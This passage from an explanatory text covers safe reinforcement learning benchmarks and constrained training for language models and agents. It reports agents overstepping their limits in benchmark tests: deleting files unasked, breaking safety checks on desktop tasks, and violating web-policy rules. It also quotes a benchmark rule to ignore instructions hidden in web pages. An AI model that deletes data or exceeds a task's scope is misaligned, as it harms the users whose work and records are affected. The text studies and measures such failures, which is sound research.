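A wrapper that returns a correct cost and a budget for that cost turn an environment into a CMDP, but the result may still be useless for testing safe RL. In CartPole, the cost adds nothing that the reward doesn't already capture, and in Space Invaders, the unconstrained agent never broke the rule. A few trial runs reveal most of these problems before anyone compares safe RL algorithms.

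### Seven conditions

| Condition | Test | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| The cost is well defined on every transition | Recompute the cost from logged transitions, including the last step of each episode | The same transition has two different costs |
| The agent can observe what the cost depends on | Retrain the agent with the full simulator state | It earns much more reward under the same budget |
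| The budget is feasible | Look for one policy that meets it | Even an agent trained only to reduce the cost exceeds it |
| The constraint binds | Train on the reward alone and measure the cost | The cost is already within the budget |
| Useful reward remains within the budget | Compare constrained agents with a policy that does nothing | The rewards are about the same |
| The reward does not already punish the event | Read the reward code, and track the unconstrained agent's cost as it learns | The cost falls as the return rises |
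| The event stands for a harm someone would want to avoid | Trace the event and its threshold to an application | The only reason for the threshold is how well some agent performed |

In Frozen Lake, we can calculate whether the cost is well defined, the budget is feasible and the constraint is binding. In a larger environment, the designer has to rely on trial runs, which may be able to prove one answer but not the opposite one. A single policy that meets the budget proves that the budget is feasible, but an agent that misses it may just have learned badly.

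Two conditions require both mathematics and judgment. The highest reward achievable within each cost budget is a mathematical fact, but someone has to decide whether that reward is useful. Whether a cost depends on hidden variables is also a mathematical fact, but the designer has to decide whether a real robot would lack the same information.

The code shows whether the reward and the cost overlap, though overlap isn't always a mistake. Whether the event that incurs the cost is harmful is purely a judgment and can't be determined from a training run.

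*On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (2022) calls a problem "tempting" when the cost constraint is binding, meaning that some unsafe policies earn more reward than the best safe policy. Without such policies, the problem reduces to ordinary RL, because an agent can ignore the cost and still find an optimal policy. The paper also points out that changing the budget can change whether an environment is tempting. A designer therefore has to test the environment and the budget together.

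Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, propose a similar test for recorded data that needs no training. The test takes the highest return among episodes at or under the budget and subtracts the highest return among episodes at or over it. If the best safe episode earned 300 and the best unsafe one earned 400, the difference is −100, and an agent that only maximizes reward is likely to be unsafe. If the difference is large and positive, ordinary offline RL may be enough, and Liu and colleagues found that it often was. The test is less reliable in very random environments, where an unsafe policy may have produced a few episodes with high reward and low cost by chance.

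### The trial runs

There are five trial runs, and Frozen Lake shows what each one measures. The figures below ignore the time limit, as before:

| Trial run | Chance of reaching the goal | Chance of falling |
|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 1.4% | 98.6% |
| Doing nothing useful (always "up") | 0% | 0% |
| Best policy for the reward alone | 82% | 18% |
| Lowest possible cost | 0% | 0% |
| Budget of 0.05 | 23% | 5% |
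| Budget of 0.10 | 47% | 10% |
| Budget of 0.15 | 70% | 15% |

Every budget here is feasible, and every budget below about 0.18 binds. With a budget of 0, no useful reward remains.

**A random policy is a good first test**, mainly of the code. If the cost is 1 on nearly every step, the designer may have reversed the safety condition. A cost that is always 0 is less informative, because random actions may rarely cause the unsafe event. For example, a Half Cheetah taking random actions is unlikely to exceed 3.2 meters per second. Ray and colleagues designed Doggo, Safety Gym's four-legged robot, so that random actions should keep it upright and move it around.

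**The next test is to run a policy that does nothing.** If its cost is within the budget, the budget is feasible. Any trained agent should also earn more reward than this policy. Ji and colleagues report that P3O had an average reward of −1.10 and a cost of 50.6 on a task where a car drives to a series of goals past fixed hazards. A car that started outside the hazards and stayed parked would do better on both measures, with a reward of about 0 and no cost.

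"Doing nothing" needs a suitable definition in each environment. A hopper that applies no torque falls over, so standing still is a better comparison. In driving, taking no action may mean continuing at the current speed toward the car ahead.

The designer should then **train an unconstrained baseline** until its return levels off, because a badly trained runner may be too slow to break a speed limit. One algorithm may not be enough. On CRAX's easiest low-ceiling task, PPO trained without the cost stayed within the budget, and Tomilin and colleagues concluded that the constraint isn't binding. But SAC, another standard algorithm they trained without the cost, exceeded the budget on the same task, so PPO had not found the behavior that makes the constraint matter.

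An unconstrained agent may also stay within the budget because the event is easy to avoid. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (2026) audits safety rules for this problem, which it calls vacuity. One of its tests checks whether having to avoid a hazard constrains the agent, or whether the map lets every policy go around it without losing reward. To check this, a designer can remove the hazard's cost and retrain. If the agent takes the same route, the cost was not constraining it.

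**The fourth run trains an agent only to reduce the cost.** The designer replaces the reward with the negative of the cost. If the agent still exceeds the budget, the budget may be infeasible. If it meets the budget, the designer should check how long its episodes last, since an agent can avoid cost by ending episodes quickly.

In a converted environment, an agent may be able to keep cost low or complete the task, but not both. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) adds safety measurements to existing tests of models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. In some tasks, every model it evaluated succeeded only through contact that the benchmark scores as unsafe. The paper suggests that the task specification, rather than the models, may be at fault in such cases. One demonstration of success without unsafe contact, by a person or a planning program, would show that a safe solution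 exists.

**The final test is to train constrained agents under a range of budgets.** The budgets can run from the cost-only agent's cost up to the unconstrained baseline's, and plotting the agents' reward against their cost gives a curve. If the budget limits average cost, the best achievable curve never dips below a straight line between two policies, because an agent can choose between them by flipping a weighted coin, as in Frozen Lake. A dip in the measured curve therefore indicates a problem with training.

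Randomly choosing between an unconstrained agent and standing still in each episode also gives a demanding minimum for constrained agents. In the results of Ji and colleagues, unconstrained PPO had a reward of 25.5 and a cost of 159 on the harder Goal task with the Point robot. If standing still has a reward and cost of 0, using PPO in about 16% of episodes and standing still in the rest would give a reward of 4.2 at a cost of 26. TRPO-Lagrangian had a reward of 4.6 at that cost, only slightly more than the mixture. P3O had a reward of 0.3 at a cost of 66, where a mixture would give 10.5. On the easier Goal task, TRPO-Lagrangian did much better, with a reward of 18.5 at a cost of 23, compared with 10.5 for the mixture.

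Agents may earn little reward at a very low cost limit even when a safe policy could earn much more. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) reports that agents on Ant, Hopper and Walker2d learned nothing about the task with a cost limit of 0, so it used a limit of 0.1. If the failures it counts are falls, a well-trained robot should be able to do the task with almost none. The limit of 0 would then be an obstacle to learning a task that can be done safely.

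### What the velocity scores settle

Ji and colleagues trained both unconstrained and constrained agents on the six velocity tasks, for 10 million steps with a target cost of 25. The table compares unconstrained PPO with one constrained agent per robot that met the target:

| Robot | PPO: return | PPO: cost | Constrained agent: return | Constrained agent: cost | Constrained algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
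| Ant | 5,978 | 958 | 3,262 | 12 | PPO-Lagrangian |
| Half Cheetah | 6,922 | 919 | 2,946 | 3 | PPO-Lagrangian |
| Hopper | 2,337 | 550 | 1,714 | 13 | CPO |
| Humanoid | 9,116 | 960 | 6,624 | 6 | PPO-Lagrangian |
| Swimmer | 120 | 165 | 81 | 22 | TRPO-Lagrangian |
| Walker2d | 6,240 | 903 | 3,207 | 15 | TRPO-Lagrangian |

The constraint binds in Ant and Hopper because no realistic policy within the budget can match the unconstrained PPO agents' scores. An ant earns 1 point per step for staying upright, plus its forward speed. If it stays at or below the speed limit of 2.62 on 975 steps, it can earn at most about 3,560 from those steps and its survival reward for the whole episode. To match PPO's return of 5,978, it would have to average about 97 meters per second on the remaining 25 steps. The same calculation for Hopper gives about 25 meters per second.

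The scores also show that the ant was speeding nearly all the time. The cost is at most 1 per step and an episode has at most 1,000 steps, so a cost of 958 means that at least 95.8% of steps were too fast. Hopper's cost of 550 is harder to interpret because its episodes end when it falls, so the designer also needs their average length. The cost would mean that 55% of steps were too fast if episodes averaged 1,000 steps, or about 92% if they averaged 600.

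The constrained agents' scores show that the budget is feasible and that useful reward remains within it, which PPO's scores alone do not show. On Ant, PPO-Lagrangian's return is about 90% of the maximum for an ant that always runs exactly at the limit. On Hopper, CPO's return is close to the corresponding maximum of 1,740. But a hopper that stood upright for the whole episode would earn about 1,000, so CPO gained only about 700 points by moving. CPO's return on Hopper is 73% of PPO's, but that figure exaggerates how much of the task remains under the constraint.

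Other conditions depend on the code rather than the scores. These tasks meet the condition on definition because the cost directly tests the current speed, the condition on observation because the robots' observations include their velocities, and the condition on overlap because the reward increases with speed instead of penalizing it.

None of these numbers is evidence that exceeding the limit is harmful. The ant's cost would be 958 whether the limit came from a safety standard or someone had picked the same number at random.

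### Safety Gym's protocol as a model

Ray and colleagues included unconstrained agents in their original evaluation of Safety Gym to show that its environments were not "trivially" safe. They also provided nine environments with no unsafe elements, so researchers could check that an algorithm could learn the task before adding a constraint. The other 18 combine three robots, three tasks and two densities of unsafe elements.

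The layout changes at random in every episode, so an agent can't achieve a low cost by memorizing one safe route. Many reward-only environments lack this protection. In Frozen Lake, for instance, the holes are in the same places in every episode by default. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* made four versions of the island navigation gridworld, with different starts, goals and water squares, to address this problem.

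For each training run, Ray and colleagues measured the final policy's average return $J_r$, its average cost $J_c$, and the cost rate $\rho_c$, which is the total cost of the whole training run divided by the number of steps. They then compared each measure with unconstrained PPO in the same environment:

$$\bar J_r = \frac{J_r}{J_r^{\text{PPO}}}, \qquad \bar M_c = \frac{\max(0,\, J_c - d)}{\max(10^{-6},\, J_c^{\text{PPO}} - d)}, \qquad \bar\rho_c = \frac{\rho_c}{\rho_c^{\text{PPO}}}.$$

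The normalized violation $\bar M_c$ is 0 for an agent within the budget and 1 for an agent that exceeds it by as much as PPO does. If PPO's cost is 125 and the budget is 25, an agent with a cost of 35 has a normalized violation of 0.1.

This formula works only if the constraint binds. If PPO's cost were 20, the denominator would be one millionth, and an agent with a cost of 26 would have a normalized violation of one million. Before using this protocol on a converted environment, researchers should check that the baseline's cost exceeds the budget.

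All agents had a budget of 25 in episodes of 1,000 steps, and every experiment used three random seeds. The averages over the 18 environments were:

| Algorithm | Trains on the cost? | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | No | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | No | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | Yes | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Yes | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | Yes | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |

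PPO-Lagrangian nearly eliminated the violations but kept only about a quarter of PPO's return. CPO kept 78% of the return but violated the constraint by a wide margin. Ray and colleagues rank every agent that violates the constraint below every agent that satisfies it, so by their rule the Lagrangian methods did better. This result contradicted the original CPO paper. Ray and colleagues attribute the difference to approximation errors in CPO and to harder environments, and caution that they tuned the algorithms by hand and might not have found the best settings.

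The average of 0.24 also combines very different results. PPO-Lagrangian's normalized return was 0.35 with the Point robot, 0.37 with the wheeled Car and 0.0 with Doggo. Unconstrained PPO learned to make Doggo walk, and constrained agents solved some of the same kinds of tasks safely with the simpler Point robot. These results suggest that the algorithms failed to combine walking with safety, but don't prove that Doggo could earn much reward within the budget.

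#### What the cost rate misses

The cost rate averages cost over all training steps, which matters if the agent learns on a real machine. With a budget of 25 per 1,000-step episode, a rate of 0.025 or less means the average training episode met the budget. Ray and colleagues prefer counting all costs to counting only those above the budget, because equal amounts of cost usually mean equal risk.

They acknowledge that the rate can't distinguish stable training from large swings. An agent whose episodes all cost 25 has a rate of 0.025, and so does an agent whose episodes alternate between 0 and 50, even though half of them are far over budget. In a very long run, later safe steps can also bring down the average enough to hide a dangerous start.

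The cumulative violation that Tomilin and colleagues report does distinguish these agents:

$$\text{CumViol} = \frac{1}{d\,(T_1-T_0)}\int_{T_0}^{T_1} \max\big(\hat C(t) - d,\; 0\big)\,dt,$$

where $\hat C(t)$ is the policy's measured cost per episode after $t$ training steps. The steady agent scores 0. If the other agent's measured cost spends half of training at 0 and half at 50, it scores 0.5, meaning that its average excess is half of the budget.

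CumViol has the opposite weakness, because it ignores all costs below the budget. An agent with a steady cost of 24 gets the same score as one with a cost of 0. Tomilin and colleagues compute it from evaluation episodes, while Ray and colleagues recommend counting the costs the agent incurs during training. Reporting both measures is easy if the logs contain the cost of every training step.

### Constraints from an operational problem

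A designer who converts a running-robot benchmark has to invent a speed limit, but many industrial problems already have limits that exist independently of RL. *SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi et al., 2025) presents nine environments based on planning problems such as scheduling power plants, managing inventory and maintaining compressors. Their constraints include how fast a generator can change its output, how much power a transmission line can carry, and how long a compressor can run before maintenance.

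The environments also allow a stronger test of feasibility. Most test cases are deterministic, so an optimization program can find the best plan that obeys every constraint. This plan shows that zero violations are possible, and its reward is the highest achievable without any. In the velocity tasks, by contrast, the best known reward within the budget is only the highest an algorithm has found so far.

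Ramanujam and colleagues tested eight safe RL algorithms and counted a problem as solved if an algorithm's reward was within 35% of the optimum and its cost was below 25. Five of the eight test cases in the main text were solved by at least one algorithm: inventory management, two versions of compressor maintenance, power plant scheduling and grid storage. None solved raw material blending or either of the two factory scheduling problems. TRPO-Lagrangian stayed within the cost limit most often, on five test cases.

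Ramanujam and colleagues attribute the failures partly to decisions that change abruptly. In factory scheduling, a small change in an action can start a different task or use up a resource that another task needs later. The algorithms improve a policy through small adjustments, which works poorly when one of them can make a plan infeasible. A speed limit on a robot largely avoids this difficulty.

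Even an environment based on a real problem can have a cost that measures more than safety. In one of the factory environments, the cost is the number of broken inventory limits plus other penalties, including one for the difference between the batch sizes the agent requested and those the program allowed. The program corrects impossible requests before they affect the simulated factory, so part of the cost measures bad requests instead of unsafe events. A budget of 25 on this sum is not the same as a limit of 25 unsafe steps, and it has no obvious meaning for a factory manager.

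The inventory environment also penalizes a backlog of unmet orders twice, since the backlog lowers the reward and, above a threshold, also adds to the cost. This may be reasonable, because a small backlog is an ordinary business expense while a large one may break a service agreement. But the reward already trains the unconstrained baseline to avoid backlogs, so a comparison with it understates how unsafe an agent would be without that incentive.

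The ranking method matters too. Ramanujam and colleagues combine reward $\tilde R$ and violation $\tilde C$, each rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, into the score

$$S_\alpha = \alpha \tilde R - (1-\alpha)\tilde C,$$

and look for algorithms that do well across many values of $\alpha$. Suppose one agent has a reward of 1 and a violation of 0.2, while another has a reward of 0.5 and no violation. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the first scores 0.4 and the second 0.25, so the less safe agent wins even if it is over budget. Under the rule that Ray and colleagues use, it would lose. Ramanujam and colleagues note that rescaling can shrink large differences in violation and favor agents with high rewards. For this reason they also report how often each algorithm met the budget.

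### Criticism of safe RL benchmarks

Ramanujam and colleagues mainly criticize existing benchmarks for concentrating on robots and leaving out the constraints of industrial decisions. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023) had earlier argued in *GUARD* that even the robotics was narrow. They wrote that Safety Gym lacked drones and robot arms and modeled contact too simply, and that Safety-Gymnasium offered few choices of robot, constraint and goal for its locomotion tasks. Their benchmark added more robots, tasks and constraints, but a designer still has to check each new combination for a binding constraint and a plausible harm.

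A more basic problem is that the simulator may be unable to measure the harm. *SafeVLA-Bench* warns that the contact forces in its results may be inaccurate. MuJoCo calculates contact once per simulation step, so it smooths out brief, strong impacts, and the recorded force depends partly on the simulator. A binary cost for "force above 50 newtons" would have the same problem, because the code could apply the rule perfectly and still miss an impact that would break a real object. Repeating some episodes with a smaller time step is a simple way to check whether the cost is stable.

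Researchers also disagree about what kind of safety the benchmarks test. Wagner and colleagues argue for a budget of 0 instead of the customary 25. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that Safety-Gymnasium assumes a budget on total cost, while the paper's method uses a threshold on each step. It converts the budget $d$ to a threshold of $d(1-\gamma)$. With a discount factor of 0.99, a budget of 25 becomes 0.25 per step, ten times the average of 0.025 that the budget allows over 1,000 undiscounted steps. The paper treats its results as a test of how closely the two kinds of constraint correspond, and argues that a mismatch doesn't mean the method has failed.

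The main defense of the existing benchmarks is that shared tasks make results comparable. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) uses Safety-Gymnasium because it is a "standardized and widely used testbed". *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) still uses all six velocity tasks, along with four navigation tasks, with 1,000-step episodes and a budget of 25. If every research group set its own speed limit, readers couldn't tell whether a better score came from a better algorithm or an easier limit.

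However, a shared threshold can be as arbitrary as a private one. Tomilin and colleagues offer a better defense of easy tasks. They designed CRAX's first level so that most existing methods could learn something, and its third to leave plenty of room for improvement. A level where PPO is already safe can still help find bugs, as CartPole does.

### What a paper should report

A paper that uses a converted benchmark should give readers enough information to rebuild the cost and repeat the trial runs:

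- the environment's name and version, and the code and order of all wrappers;
- the unsafe event, its exact threshold with units, and the reason for that threshold;
- any changes to the reward, the observation or the rules for ending an episode;
- the budget, whether it applies to discounted costs, and whether it limits an average or every episode;
- the reward, cost and average episode length of the do-nothing policy, the unconstrained baseline and the cost-only agent;
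- the same figures for each constrained agent, plus the share of episodes with a violation and the cost during training;
- the number of training runs and evaluation episodes, and how much tuning each algorithm received.

A description of a threshold can't replace its numerical value. CRAX and Safety-Gymnasium use the same speed limit for Ant, 2.62 meters per second. Tomilin and colleagues describe it as 100% of an unconstrained agent's speed, while Safety-Gymnasium's documentation says 50%. A reader who calculated the limit from each description would get values that differ by a factor of two.

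Naming the baseline algorithm isn't enough to determine a speed limit based on its performance. Ji and colleagues compared PPO in three software libraries after a million steps on the velocity tasks. On Swimmer, the average returns were 38, 113 and 274. The third library used settings tuned for each environment, which may explain part of the difference. Swimmer's return is almost entirely forward speed, so setting the limit at half of PPO's speed could give limits that differ by a factor of about seven.

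Mistakes in the environment's code can also bias a comparison without causing an error message. *Silent Reward and Environment Defects in EV Charging Simulation Benchmarks* (2026) documents five kinds of these defects in the reward, simulated environment and state encoding of a benchmark for charging electric vehicles. The paper describes several of its checks as ordinary good practice, but it measures what happened when they were missing. Publishing the cost wrapper with its tests lets other researchers look for similar defects.

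#### Baselines, tuning and random variation

Showing that a constrained agent has fewer violations than unconstrained PPO is a weak test. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this result "expected" and recommends stronger comparisons, such as PPO-Lagrangian, CPO and a rule-based safety controller. In the velocity tasks, a rule that reduces the motor torques near the speed limit would be an informative comparison. If it did as well as the trained agents, satisfying the benchmark's constraint would require little learning.

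The textbook also treats tuning as part of the method. Each algorithm should have a comparable opportunity to perform well, though their settings don't need to be identical. Researchers shouldn't choose settings by reward alone, since that favors agents that exceed the budget. One option is to choose the setting with the highest reward among those that met the budget, then evaluate it in new episodes.

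A result based on only a few training runs can look more certain than it is. Tomilin and colleagues trained each algorithm 20 times on CRAX's easiest tasks and calculated 95% confidence intervals from different numbers of runs. On average, the interval extended about 90% of the mean in each direction with two runs, 40% with three and 22% with five. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three runs than with 20, because the first three happened to give similar results. They chose ten runs, which still left intervals of about 30% on the hardest tasks.

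*Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) is a useful example of how to report these details. It lists the random seeds for each set of training runs and states that its driving evaluation uses 50 episodes from the same pool of scenarios as training, so readers know that those results don't test unfamiliar roads. The paper also reports that one of its simulators can't reproduce an episode's starting state from a seed, and that runs of another can differ substantially even with identical settings. In these environments, publishing the seeds doesn't make the results reproducible, so logs of each episode's reward, cost and length are especially valuable.

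## Adding constraints to language-model training and agent tasks

A designer can also add a cost when the environment is a conversation, a website or a code repository. For a language model, the state is the text and other information it has received so far, and the action is what it writes or does next. The reward is usually a score for how much people like a response, or for whether the model completed a task. Neither score necessarily falls when the model causes harm, so an agent that finishes an office task by deleting a colleague's files can still get the full reward.

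Some researchers train the model to keep a cost within a limit, which makes training a constrained optimization problem. Others use violations only to measure how safe a finished agent is, so the agent receives no cost to learn from.

### Safe RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to train chatbots. People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and RL trains the chatbot to write responses that the reward model scores highly. Each preference combines helpfulness and safety into one judgment. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful but a refusal is safer, so an annotator picking the "better" response must weigh helpfulness against safety.

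In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. The crowdworkers labeled a response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, then ranked responses to the same prompt once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They agreed with each other on 69% of helpfulness rankings and 67% of harmlessness rankings, compared with 62% when they gave one overall preference.

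The helpfulness rankings train a reward model, and the harmlessness data train a cost model. Rankings alone can't support a limit on cost, because adding 5 to every response's cost leaves all the rankings unchanged. The safe and unsafe labels fix the zero point. For a pair in which response $y_1$ is more harmful than $y_2$, training minimizes

$$-\log\sigma\big(C(y_1)-C(y_2)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_1\,C(y_1)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_2\,C(y_2)\big),$$

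where $C$ is the learned cost, $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$, and $s$ is $+1$ for an unsafe response and $-1$ for a safe one. The first term gives the more harmful response a higher cost. The other two push unsafe responses above zero and safe ones below it.

Dai and colleagues wanted every response to have a cost of at most 0, but this is hard to guarantee with RL, so they constrained the average instead:

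$$\mathbb{E}[C(y)] + d \le 0.$$

The budget is therefore $-d$, and a larger $d$ makes the limit stricter. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) writes the limit as $\mathbb{E}[C(y)] \le d$, where a larger $d$ makes it looser, so a value copied from one paper to the other would have the wrong sign.

This budget limits the average cost, not the rate of harmful responses. The average is 0 if nine responses have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 9, or if nine have a cost of 1 and one has a cost of −9. One in ten responses is harmful in the first case, and nine in ten are in the second. With a binary cost, equal to 1 when $C(y)$ is above 0 and 0 otherwise, the budget would limit the rate directly.

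Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a small open chatbot, with the Lagrangian method. They ran the whole process three times, and from the second round they added prompts that researchers had written to provoke harmful answers. Human labelers judged 53.08% of the original model's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% after the third round. Human ratings of helpfulness also rose, so the model wasn't just refusing everything.

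The drop from 53% to 2% reflects three rounds of new data as well as the constraint. A better test of the constraint is the comparison between the adjusted multiplier and seven fixed penalty weights from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less, and of 5 or more, improved one objective at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but still fell short of the adjusted multiplier in GPT-4's evaluations.

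Like other learned costs, this one contains errors. On test data, the cost model matched about 96% of the safety labels in the first round and about 85% in the later rounds.

### What followed Safe RLHF

Later work has kept the separate reward and cost but changed other parts of the method. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends it to models that take images as well as text. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) treats each token, a word or piece of a word, as an action in a CMDP. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost as the model generates text. The same paper describes HC-RLHF, which replaces the limit on average cost with a high-confidence guarantee, and SafeDPO, which replaces RL with supervised learning. Researchers still use the reward and cost models from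 Safe RLHF to test new algorithms, as in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

*Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026) sets limits that are easier to interpret. The model answers requests that combine text and images. On harmful requests, the cost is the estimated probability that the response gives real help. On harmless requests, it is the estimated probability that the response is a refusal. Each cost has a budget of 10%, so a model can't meet the constraints by refusing everything.

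The estimates come from another language model, and their average can be wrong even when that model ranks responses well. If they overstate a rate by $b$ on average, a budget of $\varepsilon$ enforces a limit of $\varepsilon - b$. On harmless requests, the refusal probabilities from Han's scorer averaged 18%, while the labeled refusal rate was 2%. The 10% budget therefore limited the true refusal rate to −6%, which is impossible. As a result, the multiplier kept rising and pushed the trained model away from refusing, even when it should have refused.

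A second problem is that the training algorithm can cancel the effect of the multiplier $\lambda$. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples several responses to each prompt, then rescales each reward by subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Suppose the reward is $1-(1+\lambda)p$, where $p$ is the probability of harm, and two responses to a harmful request have harm probabilities of 0.1 and 0.3. With $\lambda = 0$ the rewards are 0.9 and 0.7, and with $\lambda = 4$ they are 0.5 and −0.5. GRPO rescales both pairs to 1 and −1, so raising $\lambda$ has no effect. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis and de Schaetzen, 2026) avoids such distortions by rescaling the reward and the cost separately before combining them.

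Han corrected the scorer's averages using labeled responses and tested the budgets with two versions of GRPO that let the multiplier take effect. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses to 1,037 adversarial prompts that weren't used in training, averaged over three runs:

| Version of GRPO | No budget | Budget, original scores | Budget, corrected scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward and cost rescaled separately | 8.9 | 7.6 | 4.8 |
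| No division by the standard deviation | 13.1 | 11.9 | 6.1 |

Most of the improvement came from the correction. Refusals of harmless requests rose to 4% in both versions, which is within the budget.

In the first row, the model trained without a budget was already below 10% on these test prompts. The budget still affected training because it applied to different prompts, which Han had chosen because the original model sometimes answered them harmfully. A budget on a harm rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which prompts it covers.

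The same language model supplied the labels for the correction and judged the results, which could favor the corrected version. When Han used another model's labels to check for this, harm in the second row was 6.6% instead of 6.1%.

### A medical agent trained under a cost

*GPAgentBench-2K* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) formulates an agent task as a CMDP from the start. The agent plays a family doctor who can question a simulated patient, examine them, order tests, diagnose, treat or refer. The 2,428 cases come from real medical records. The agent earns reward for a correct diagnosis and treatment. The safety cost is 1 if the agent treats a patient who needed a referral or refers one who didn't, and the cost budget is 0. A program detects violations by comparing the agent's final action with a label that two senior physicians checked.

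Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with ordinary GRPO and with the constrained version from Girgis and de Schaetzen:

| Model | Correct diagnoses | Missed referrals | Unnecessary referrals | Wrong final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40.4% | 89.6% | 21.1% | 52.6% |
| GRPO | 48.5% | 83.6% | 28.5% | 51.3% |
| Constrained GRPO | 52.2% | 82.1% | 26.1% | 49.0% |

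The constrained agent far exceeded its budget of 0, with an average cost of 0.49. It also spent $435 per patient on tests, against a budget of about $100. The two trained agents differed by only three missed referrals among the 201 test patients who needed one.

The budget of 0 may be part of the difficulty, because it means the multiplier can never fall. Chen and colleagues capped the multiplier at 6 to keep training stable, and once it reaches the cap, the method just applies a fixed penalty.

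The cost also counts missed and unnecessary referrals equally. An agent that never referred anyone would be wrong in 201 of the 485 test cases (41%), a lower cost than the constrained agent's, but it would miss every patient who needed a specialist. Separate costs for the two mistakes, each with its own budget, would prevent such an agent from looking safer.

### Policy rules for web tasks

Levy, Wiesel and colleagues (2024), in *ST-WebAgentBench*, added safety rules to web tasks, many of them from an existing benchmark called WebArena. An agent works in a browser on tasks such as editing a customer's contact details. The current version has 375 tasks and 3,057 rules, which fall into six groups:

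- **User consent:** ask before an irreversible action.
- **Boundaries:** stay out of pages and data the task doesn't need.
- **Strict execution:** don't invent information or take extra actions.
- **Hierarchy:** follow the organization's rules over the user's wishes.
- **Security:** ignore instructions hidden in web pages and protect private data.
- **Error handling:** report problems and missing information.

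The agent sees the rules that apply at every step. Programs detect violations by checking things like the pages the agent visited, the buttons it clicked and the text it entered.

The main measure is Completion under Policy (CuP). If $C_t$ is 1 when the agent completes task $t$ and $V_t$ is the number of violations, then

$$\text{CuP} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} C_t \cdot \mathbf{1}[V_t = 0],$$

where $T$ is the number of tasks and the indicator is 1 only if the agent broke no rule. Doing nothing breaks few rules but also completes no tasks, so it scores zero.

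In the 2026 revision of the paper, three agents built on GPT-4o completed 24.3% of tasks on average, but their CuP was 15.0%. About 38% of completed tasks therefore involved a violation. CuP fell from 18.2% on tasks with one rule to 7.1% on tasks with the most rules, while completion rates hardly changed. These agents are now old, so their results are weak evidence of what current models can do.

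The results also count the best of three attempts at each task. When all three attempts had to succeed without a violation, the agents scored between 2% and 5%. The stricter measure is more relevant to safety, since a successful third attempt doesn't restore a record the agent deleted on the first.

CuP would be a poor substitute for a cost in training. It gives 0 both to an agent that fails harmlessly and to one that deletes a customer's records, much as Frozen Lake gives 0 for both a timeout and a fall. An agent trained to maximize CuP would have no reason to obey the rules once it expected to fail the task.

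### Desktop tasks and code repositories

*OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) adapts 40 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer work, into 45 new ones. Each new task keeps the original instruction but changes the files, settings or data so that an easy way of doing the task would cause damage. In one task, the user asks the agent to clear their YouTube history, and the browser now contains other history that the agent should leave alone. Programs check whether the agent completed the original task and whether it preserved everything else.

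Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed all 45 tasks, so its original success score would have been 100%, but it broke a safety condition in 17 of them (38%). The test is well controlled, because the agent could already do the original tasks and every modified task has a safe solution. It is small, though, so each task changes the result by about two percentage points. The modifications also change the starting files instead of only adding a wrapper, so scores on the original OSWorld tasks aren't a baseline for the new ones.

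*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for programming. It includes about 7,400 tasks built from 115 real code repositories in DevEval, an existing benchmark, and defines 11 kinds of misbehavior. Programs detect some kinds by analyzing the code or comparing files before and after, and a language model judges the others from the agent's logs. In file-management tasks, the smolagents agent, running GPT-5, deleted files without being asked in 24% of cases.

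Some of the 11 measures are unsuitable as safety costs. Unrequested deletion is clearly unsafe, but invalid code and failure to follow the instruction are task failures, so the average over all 11 mixes safety with competence. *V3AST-Bench* (2026), which tests coding agents on 212 risky tasks, checks harm and task success separately. It also includes matching tasks that show whether an agent can do the work, so that incapable agents aren't mistaken for safe ones.

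Sometimes the existing reward already penalizes the violation. *NOMOS* (2026) tests a program that blocks forbidden actions in τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark. In the airline tasks, a forbidden cancellation leaves the database in the wrong state, so the benchmark counts it as a failure. Blocking these actions improved task success. A separate cost for forbidden actions would largely repeat the reward, as in CartPole.

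### From a score to a training cost

The table compares the cases above that either train on a cost or could supply one:

| Work | Unsafe event | Cost and limit | Who judges | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | Harm in any of 14 categories | Learned score, average at most $-d$ | A model trained on crowdworkers' labels | Training |
| Han | Helping with a harmful request, or refusing a harmless one | Estimated probability, 10% for each | A language model, corrected with labels | Training |
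| Chen and colleagues | Wrong choice between treatment and referral | 1 per wrong choice, budget 0 | A program, using physician-checked labels | Training and scoring |
| Levy and colleagues | Breaking a policy rule | Number of violations, none allowed for credit | Programs | Scoring |
| Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan | Damage or exposure beyond the task | Failed safety checks, none allowed for credit | Programs | Scoring |
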